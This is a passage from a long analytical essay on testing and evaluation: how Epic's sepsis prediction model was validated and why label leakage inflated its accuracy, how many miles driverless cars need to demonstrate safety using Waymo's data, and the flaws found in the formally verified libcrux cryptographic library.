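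Epic had stronger evidence from a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Staff saw the model's alerts for 285 patients, and the researchers silenced them for another 313. According to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner and spent more of the next 28 days out of hospital. The trial tested whether alerts change care, which accuracy figures do not measure. Even a mediocre model may well help in a busy emergency department by prompting staff to check a patient again. But the trial was small and took place at one site, and another study found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

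Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% fall in deaths among sepsis patients. This association does not show that the alerts caused the fall.

### Before and after the doctor acts

The same model scored around 0.8 for Epic and 0.63 in Michigan. Singh attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis, not to a miscalculation. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports his explanation that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Epic had in effect trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Researchers at MetroHealth also got results in line with Epic's. Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*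 reports that Singh suspected they had included scores from after patients developed sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this timing matters. They used 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each patient with sepsis they found the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test that can indicate failing organs). They took any of these as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal definition. They then evaluated the model three times, and each time counted only the scores up to a certain point:

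| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The high score in the top row includes predictions made when patients already had sepsis. The middle row closely matches the 2021 result. In the bottom row, about 5% of alerts were correct, which is about as accurate as picking patients at random, since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis.

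The scores alone do not explain why accuracy drops so sharply at the moment a doctor places an order. The list of inputs does, because it includes antibiotics. A logistic regression calculates

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)),

where each *x* is an item in the record and each *b* is its weight. Suppose a patient's risk is 3%, and that an antibiotic order has a weight of 0.9 (an invented figure). The order multiplies the odds by e^0.9, or about 2.5, and the risk rises to 7%. The patient's condition has not changed, but the score has crossed the threshold of 6, and the doctor who ordered the antibiotics receives an alert suggesting that the patient may have sepsis.

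Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. An antibiotic order is already in the record when Epic's model calculates its score, unlike the addresses that Rotterdam's investigators entered afterwards. The order does predict sepsis, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. Jenna Wiens, who led the 2024 study, suspects that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

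Some of the drop probably comes from a lack of early data rather than leakage. The record contains less information early in a stay, which would make any model less accurate. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. When they counted only predictions made before the first order, its area under the curve fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. If the lack of early data hurt both models equally, it accounts for more than half of the Epic model's drop.

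The evaluation method may also have exaggerated the drop. It uses each patient's highest score during the period, and patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, long enough for more than 200 scores. Half of those with sepsis met the definition within five hours, and the first order usually came sooner, so their scores had far fewer chances to reach a high value. This could help explain why a model ends up slightly below 0.5. It does not excuse the alerts' poor performance, because a hospital also acts on the first score to cross the threshold.

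Epic told Becker's that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients. In 2021 it had denied that the model was secret, saying that administrators at customer hospitals could see its formula and inputs. An administrator could therefore have seen that antibiotics were among the inputs, but only a test on patients could show how much they mattered.

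### Other hospitals and other years

The model might have performed worse at Michigan than it does elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 patients or visits, and reported an average area under the curve of 0.65. But chance explains almost none of the variation between the studies, so the average doesn't reliably predict how well the model will perform at any one hospital.

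Some of the variation is simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of patients who develop sepsis, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of patients without sepsis who trigger an alert. The share of alerts that are correct is then

*s p* / (*s p* + *f* (1 − *p*)).

With Michigan's figures of *s* = 0.33, *f* = 0.17 and *p* = 0.066, 12% of alerts are correct. At a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, the model would be correct in 4% of its alerts, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

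Sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, which is where staff might most want a warning.

A hospital's own patients can also change abruptly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. According to EHRIntelligence, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of these alerts may have been useful, since many of the new patients were very ill. Michigan's nurses still found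 them exhausting, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020. Any accuracy figure from 2019 was out of date, even though nobody had altered the model.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in November 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, based on documents STAT obtained, that the company addressed several of the critics' points. It recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders. The new version consists of decision trees, like Rotterdam's fraud model. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original, so the 2021 results remain relevant.

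Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had trained it locally. At each site, they set the threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Area under the curve, before sepsis | Area under the curve, before first order | Threshold | Alerts that were correct |
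|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The new version's accuracy barely falls when the researchers exclude scores from after a clinician's first order, so Epic seems to have largely fixed the original's worst problem. The old version kept running silently in the background, so the researchers could compare the two directly on the same patients. The old version's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's was higher at every site. At Michigan, the new version's positive predictive value of 13% looks no better than the 12% reported in 2021, but the model caught 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33%, in a sample where sepsis was rarer.

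The thresholds show that Epic was right about local tuning, at least for this version. A Michigan hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

The test also left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival, before the result of a basic blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught there from 60% to 42%, though an early-warning tool could have given little warning for people who arrived so ill.

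Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that the usual method of evaluation hides this burden of false alarms. A patient who stays four days receives nearly 400 scores, and the usual method keeps only the highest one before onset. In their study of 31,951 stays, the new version's area under the curve was 0.86 by that method but 0.62 when every score counted separately. The share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%. The lower figures are closer to what a nurse experiences if every high score produces an alert, while the higher ones are more relevant if the hospital uses the model once per patient, for instance to draw up a watchlist.

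### What counts as sepsis

All these figures depend on which patients are counted as having sepsis, and that is uncertain. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and Tasi tested the new version against several definitions. Its accuracy and how much warning it gave varied considerably between them.

Wong and colleagues used the international Sepsis-3 definition, which requires organ failure and a suspected infection. In hospital records, "suspected" means that someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated for infection therefore counts as not having sepsis, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. As a result, the test can't measure how well the model detects cases that every clinician missed, where it would be most valuable.

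Using a model can also cause an error in the opposite direction. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, so the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in how common sepsis was at their sites after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

The definition may also set the time of onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. The new version's correct alerts typically came only 1.9 hours before patients met Sepsis-3 at Emory and 4.2 hours before at MetroHealth, which is late by the clinicians' standard.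 However, clinicians on a real ward are slower than those reading a case summary, and the correct alerts at the four sites still came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first actual order.

### The work behind a test

These tests required every score and the time the software produced it, along with the times of orders, laboratory results and diagnoses for tens of thousands of patients, but not Epic's source code or weights. Only hospitals have such records, so an outside auditor would need their cooperation, as well as permission from an ethics board. For the 2024 study, clinical analysts and engineers checked by hand that their software had picked up the right treatment orders. The 2026 study had 16 authors and needed approval at every site. The sites shared no patient data, so each health system analysed its own records over periods of two to 17 months.

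An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work, just as they pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients. Epic's director of nursing recommended a similar approach in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, praising MetroHealth for validating the model before trying it live.

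Local training improves the model's fit but adds to the work of testing it. Each hospital that retrains the second version gets different weights, so even a careful test in Cleveland evaluates a different model from the one a hospital elsewhere uses.

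## Driverless cars: how much testing rare failures require

About 7% of the Michigan hospital stays involved sepsis, so the researchers had thousands of cases to measure how often Epic's model missed it. Deaths on American roads are far rarer, at about one for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet of driverless cars can drive millions of miles without a death and still not have shown that it is as safe as human drivers.

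### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that it passes all of *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A tester who has seen *n* clean trials wants to know the highest *p* that is still plausible. By the usual convention, 95% confidence means rejecting any *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

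*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials the limit is 0.3%, because a system that fails an average of three times per 1,000 trials would still complete 1,000 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

The rule depends on the trials being independent. A thousand trips down one empty street on one afternoon provide far less evidence than a thousand trips across a city. The trials must also resemble later use, because results can carry over badly from one setting to another, as happened when the first sepsis model was used on a different set of patients.

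### From 275 million miles to 215 billion

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock treated each mile driven as a statistical trial. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

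Showing a modest improvement takes much longer, because the tester has to distinguish two similar rates. Suppose the car's true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, the expected number of deaths is about 54 with human drivers and 43 with the car. Counts of rare events vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the count, here 6.6. For 95% confidence the gap must be at least 1.645 times that, or about 11 deaths, which is the same as the expected gap. So even after 5 billion miles, the test would fail to show the improvement about half the time by chance.

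To raise the chance of success to 80%, the tester needs

*n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(*H* − λ))²

miles, where *H* is the human death rate and λ is the car's. That comes to 11 billion miles for a 20% improvement and 215 billion for a 5% improvement, since the difference between the rates is squared. A large improvement is much easier to show. If the car's death rate were 80% lower, about 580 million miles would be enough in most cases.

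Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety" at a time when Google's whole test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Their conclusion still largely holds for deaths, but no longer for injuries.

### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, publishes its mileage and crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table compares their crashes with the number Waymo expects of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Some counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

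| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Three serious crashes is a small number, but even eight would have been 86% below the figure for human drivers.

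The evidence quickly becomes weaker when the data are divided by city, crash type or road type. In the Atlanta area, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes, after 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo also had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against 13 expected, a difference that is not statistically significant. It has too few freeway miles to report freeway results.

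Waymo does not report deaths separately either, because it considers its mileage too small. A rough calculation suggests that the mileage is close to sufficient. Human drivers in an independent study, described below, had 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo's count can hardly be above three, its total for serious injuries and deaths together. If at most one of the three was fatal, Waymo has probably beaten the human rate. If two were, the evidence is slightly too weak to show this, since human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 6% of the time.

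Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but that benchmark applies only if no one dies, whoever is at fault. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer and longtime researcher of self-driving car safety, thinks Waymo will need a billion miles before anyone knows how its death rate compares with that of human drivers (The New Republic, *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*).

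*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024 with 222 billion human miles. Companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, so the researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all companies, 159 of 736 crashes met or might have met this test. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. It was unknown whether seven of the Waymo crashes had injured anyone, and if all seven had, the reduction would have been about 72%.

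In this smaller sample, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate. But that estimate was based on three crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to more than three times as high.

### The human baseline

Waymo calculates crash rates for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so comparing its rate with the lower figure would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

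Two further adjustments raise the injury crash rate for human drivers. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

These adjustments can have a large effect. Waymo's human baseline for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the wider urban area without them. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the baseline by a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice and weighting of areas. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own baseline but only 47% below the lower one. The 47% figure understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported and its cars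 spend more time on busy streets. Still, the evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes is stronger than the evidence for exactly how many fewer. The airbag figures are a useful check because Waymo does not correct them for unreported crashes and still finds 82% fewer.

Critics also object to using the average driver as a standard. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the average includes the worst drivers, such as those who are drunk or texting. In other research, Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the road, but such people have no known crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with drivers of newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which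 found 92% fewer injury claims than for all drivers and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest vehicles. The age of human drivers' cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos in the institute's study had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 66% of the human drivers' crashes in one comparison injured someone, compared with 28% of the driverless cars' crashes, or 44% when the driverless car had passengers. Empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between 66% and 28%. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes. This is a good answer, but it does not show how much safer the ride is for a passenger.

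Koopman objects that most of the miles come from places with good driving conditions, such as Phoenix and the Bay Area. The human baseline comes from the same places, so the comparison is fair, but it provides little evidence about how the cars perform in snow.

Other companies don't publish enough detail about their driverless mileage for anyone to calculate such rates, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes. Jang avoids the need for mileage data by comparing how often cars hit others from behind with how often they are hit from behind. For human drivers as a group, the two numbers are exactly equal. Driverless cars hit others about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. The method assumes that being hit depends only on how much a car drives, so a car that gets hit more often because it brakes abruptly would look safer than it is.

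### Getting more from each test

The simplest way to reduce the mileage is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list replying to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, which would take about a million miles. Bishop argued that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. This assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as likely to kill as a human driver's. Waymo's data suggest that the mix of minor and serious crashes does change, so far for the better, with serious crashes down by more than injuries overall. It could also change for the worse if a car avoided minor crashes but had fatal ones because it failed to recognise one kind of obstacle at high speed.

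Simulation replaces road miles with computer time. Engineers tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system this way, on 1.5 million simulated encounters. *TeraSim* (2025) ran the open-source driving software Autoware through about 6,000 episodes in simulated traffic and measured 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. A crash rate this high is easy to measure, but it is harder to establish whether simulated drivers and pedestrians behave like real ones. The researchers also gave Autoware perfect information about its surroundings, so the test could not reveal errors in what a car's sensors detect.

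Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the situations in which human drivers have fatal crashes may not be the ones in which the software is most likely to fail.

A third approach is to oversample dangerous situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car once in 100,000 miles, and the car fails to stop in time once in 1,000 such cases. The car then fails this way once per 100 million miles, and a tester would need 300 million road miles without such a failure to show that the rate was no higher. Staging the same event 3,000 times without a failure, on a track or in a simulator, supports the same claim.

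With many kinds of hazard, the tester can draw situations from a more dangerous mix than real traffic and correct for it afterwards. Each failure counts with the weight

*w* = (how often the situation occurs on the road)/(how often it occurs in the test).

If the test makes a hazard 1,000 times as common, each failure counts as a thousandth of one. The tester must know the hazard's real frequency, because a tenfold error in it produces a tenfold error in the estimated risk. The list of hazards must also be complete, because a situation that nobody includes contributes nothing to the estimate. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. A tester who hadn't thought of closed ramps would have missed this risk.

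### When the software changes

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ assumes that *p* is the same in every trial. A software update can raise or lower *p*, so strictly the count of clean miles starts again at zero for the new version. The same problem arose when New York's DNA laboratory changed FST after validating it.

Waymo adds up the miles driven by all versions of its driving system. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data for each version, that recent miles make up most of the total anyway, and that safety researchers commonly group different makers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking. Combining the miles is reasonable for judging the service's record so far, but less so for judging the version now on the road, for which Waymo relies on a separate set of checks before each release.

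The number of test miles needed depends on how rare the type of crash is. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in seven months, or about 15 million a month. If Waymo released a new version every month, each version would drive about 15 million miles. Human drivers would have about 24 airbag crashes over that distance, which is plenty for a comparison. But a month with no serious crashes would only show that the version's serious-crash rate was below 0.2 per million miles, barely under the human rate of 0.21.

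Engineers can carry over some confidence from earlier versions if they have reason to think an update is safe. Suppose they believe there is a 10% chance that it has raised the death rate from 0.1 to 10 deaths per 100 million miles. After 30 million miles without a death, that chance falls to 0.6%. If they had started at 50%, it would still be 5%. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on the safety engineers' list by someone who co-wrote a follow-up to the RAND report, also argues that what one can conclude from safe driving depends heavily on how confident one could be beforehand.

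An update meant to fix a fault needs its own test. Waymo robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and the company said it had finished installing corrected software on 17 November 2025. A year later federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so its crash statistics would not have revealed the fault. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that cars with the new software fail at fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000.

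## The libcrux cryptographic library: errors found in formally verified code

A proof can cover every input a program accepts, unlike a road test, which can sample only some of the situations a car will meet. Much of a machine-learning system is ordinary code that loads data, applies thresholds and filters outputs. Programmers can prove this code correct with the same methods they use for other software, but proofs about learned weights need different tools.

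Cryptographic libraries supply the encryption and digital signatures that other programs rely on. The company Cryspen wrote much of one such library, libcrux, in the programming language Rust and proved parts of it correct. According to the OpenSSL Conference's *High-Assurance Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025), Firefox, OpenSSH and the messaging app Signal have adopted libcrux's code for resisting attacks by quantum computers. In 2026 Nadim Kobeissi of the auditing firm Symbolic Software published a critical review of libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. The review, *Verification Theatre*, describes thirteen flaws, eleven of them new. Nine were in code that had no proof, and four were in the specifications and proofs.

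### How a program proof works

Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, explain their method with a tiny function. It comes from ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, which works with remainders after division by 3,329. The function and its two conditions fit on three lines:

- Before: *x* is a whole number from 0 to 6,657.
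- Program: compute *q* = *x* × 1,290,168 / 2³², rounded down, then replace *x* with *x* − 3,329 × *q*.
- After: *x* is the remainder of its original value divided by 3,329.

The proof may assume the first line, called the precondition, and must establish the last, the postcondition. The constant 1,290,168 is 2³²/3,329 rounded up, so *q* should equal *x*/3,329 rounded down. If *x* is 5,000, then *q* is 1 and the result is 1,671. Because the constant is slightly too large, the proof must show that the resulting excess never raises *q* to the next whole number. It can't, because the excess is less than a millionth and *x*/3,329 is always at least 1/3,329 below the next whole number. The proof must also show that no intermediate result is negative or exceeds 64 bits.

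A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Suppose a programmer mistypes the constant as 1,290,167. For *x* = 3,329 the function then returns 3,329 instead of 0, but it is correct for the other 6,657 inputs. A test on 1,000 random inputs would miss the error 86% of the time. The checker would reject the proof, because the postcondition fails for one permitted input. Trying all 6,658 inputs would also reveal the error, but most programs have far too many inputs for that.

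Proofs of small functions combine into proofs of large programs. A proof about any code that calls this function must show that the input passed to it is below 6,658, and can then rely on the function's result without re-examining how the function works.

### What people still have to trust

Someone has to write the specification, usually by transcribing an official standard into a formal language. If the transcription is wrong, the checker compares the code against an incorrect specification.

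Checkers also don't read Rust directly. Cryspen's tool, hax, translates Rust programs into F*, a language for writing proofs. Ho and colleagues use Aeneas to translate them into Lean, another such language. If a translation changes what the program does, the proof is about a different program.

Fast cryptographic code also uses special processor instructions. The people writing the proof read the manufacturer's manual and record what each instruction does as an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. They also have to trust the checker and the compiler that turns the Rust code into machine code.

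Ho and colleagues applied their method to SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. They covered 16,680 lines of Rust, some of it experimental, with 124,777 lines of proof steps. Lean checks those steps, so nobody needs to read them, but people do need to review the 2,827 lines of core specifications and hardware descriptions, as well as the final statement proved about each public function. The team kept its specifications as close to the standards as possible, line by line, and ran them on official test examples. It also compared most of its descriptions of processor instructions with real processors.

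### Where the thirteen flaws were

| Location of the error | Flaws | Example | Effect on the running library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without a proof | 9 | A signature check that could never fail | Real faults, including failed decryption in Signal |
| Specification | 2 | A wrong rounding constant | None, because the code was right |
| Statement inside a proof | 1 | A claim that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | None reported |
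| Assumption about hardware | 1 | Multiplication of *x* by *y* defined as *x* times *x* | None |

Two of the nine faults in unproved code concerned ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. The standard requires programs that check signatures to reject any in which certain numbers are too large. The limit is 130,994 for the smallest version of ML-DSA, but Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) shows that a doubled constant had raised it to 262,066 in libcrux. The signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. A dishonest signer could therefore produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other software refused. In the second fault, the code applied a similar limit to the previous row of data instead of the current one. GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* advisories confirm this fault and describe another bug in the version for processors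 with Intel's AVX2 instructions.

Cryspen's build files listed 27 ML-DSA modules for verification, mostly low-level arithmetic and encoding. They exempted the main code for generating keys, signing and checking signatures, where a user would most expect a proof.

In hpke-rs, a 32-bit counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. Each message must use a different number from this counter, and with one common encryption method, a repeated number lets an attacker forge messages.

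Both specification errors were in ML-KEM. To save space, it compresses numbers to *d* bits and later expands them again. The standard expands a compressed number *y* to

(3,329 × *y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*, rounded down.

In decompression, adding half the divisor before rounding down gives the nearest whole number. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, the correct number for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. For *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of the standard's 0. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports that the two formulas disagree on every input at all five compression levels in use. This is slightly overstated, because at *d* = 11 they agree on about 69% of inputs, including zero. The other specification error omitted a conversion step in encryption, so the formula added numbers in two incompatible forms.

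The Rust code was right in both places, but the definitions were wrong. Because the two give different answers, a working checker could not have accepted a proof that they matched. Cryspen would have discovered both errors on its first attempt to check the missing proofs. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that even finished proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. Specification errors are more dangerous when the code contains the same mistake, because the proof then succeeds.

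The errors survived because the build skipped the relevant checks. By default, it also skipped modules that took a long time to verify. One of these modules contained a false claim that a function producing numbers from 0 to 4,095 produced only numbers that fit in one bit. Cryspen's status table listed the module as fully verified, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated job that turned on the check for it.

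The hardware error was in the description of a multiplication instruction. The description ignored the second input, so 3 times 5 would be 9, though the real processor multiplies correctly. Symbolic Software concludes that the checker would therefore accept incorrect code. That seems doubtful because, by the firm's own account, the file hides the faulty definition from the checker, which works from separate axioms that describe multiplication correctly. But those axioms contradict the definition, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, so the proofs lose their formal guarantee even if their conclusions are true.

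### Gaps in the translation

Kobeissi's second paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), examines hax. The tool changes a program in 35 steps before it reaches F*, and nobody has proved that these steps preserve the program's meaning. Kobeissi demonstrates the gaps with five programs written for that purpose, not with faults found in libcrux.

One of the errors misuses a command that lets developers state a fact without proving it. The program is supposed to clear a bit of a secret key but sets it instead, and the next line makes the checker assume the bit is clear. This contradiction lets the checker accept every later claim in the function. Ordinary tests that sign a message and check the signature still pass.

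Another program uses ChaCha20, an encryption method that rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F* library specifies only that a rotation returns a 32-bit number, not which one. A version that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places would therefore pass the same proof, though it would immediately fail the standard test examples.

A third concerns numbers that grow too large for their storage. The translation assumes that the program then stops. Rust programs do stop in the mode developers use for testing, but in the mode they normally use for release, the number silently wraps around.

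The remaining two involve loops that repeat until some condition holds. Unless the developer adds a note on why such a loop must end, hax gives F* a description that doesn't let it prove anything about the loop's result. ML-DSA needs such a loop to discard signatures that would reveal something about the secret key. Without this loop, an attacker could recover the key from about 1,000 signatures.

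Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports that three of the five programs passed F*'s full check. The two with loops failed for an unrelated technical reason, but the firm says projects using hax usually exempt such modules from the check. The firm also found that hax works as claimed for plain arithmetic and loops with a fixed number of rounds. It recommended translating from a later stage of Rust's compiler, as Aeneas does, and Cryspen now offers a version of hax built on Aeneas.

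### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded to the first findings on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that libcrux was still a pre-release version, and that reviewers and testers must examine everything else. He admitted that he had introduced one of the bugs himself, in code that his test machines never ran. In his experience, bugs appear mostly in the unproved code around a verified core. HACL*, an older library whose code libcrux reuses, had two specification errors in nine years and more frequent faults in its unproved parts.

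He also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". In response, Symbolic Software published the first three of the four specification and proof errors. None of the four made the library compute a wrong answer, so they do not refute his claim if "code" means the program that runs. They do undermine Cryspen's account of its proofs. Bhargavan says that developers must verify all the code again before merging any change, but the public build settings that Symbolic Software quotes contradict this.

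Symbolic Software has a commercial interest in the dispute. Its *Cryptography audits, from design to code* offers reviews of verification claims and advertises the libcrux work as an example, and the firm has also released a competitor to hpke-rs. Its tone is often harsher than its evidence warrants, but the main findings don't depend on its word. Cryspen fixed the two ML-DSA faults about two weeks after the firm published them and credited the discoverer.

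Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code as in libcrux. The two projects differed in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically. In June 2026 Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a new company, CE Labs, and kept the work on verification tools (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026).

### Twelve defective programs with valid proofs

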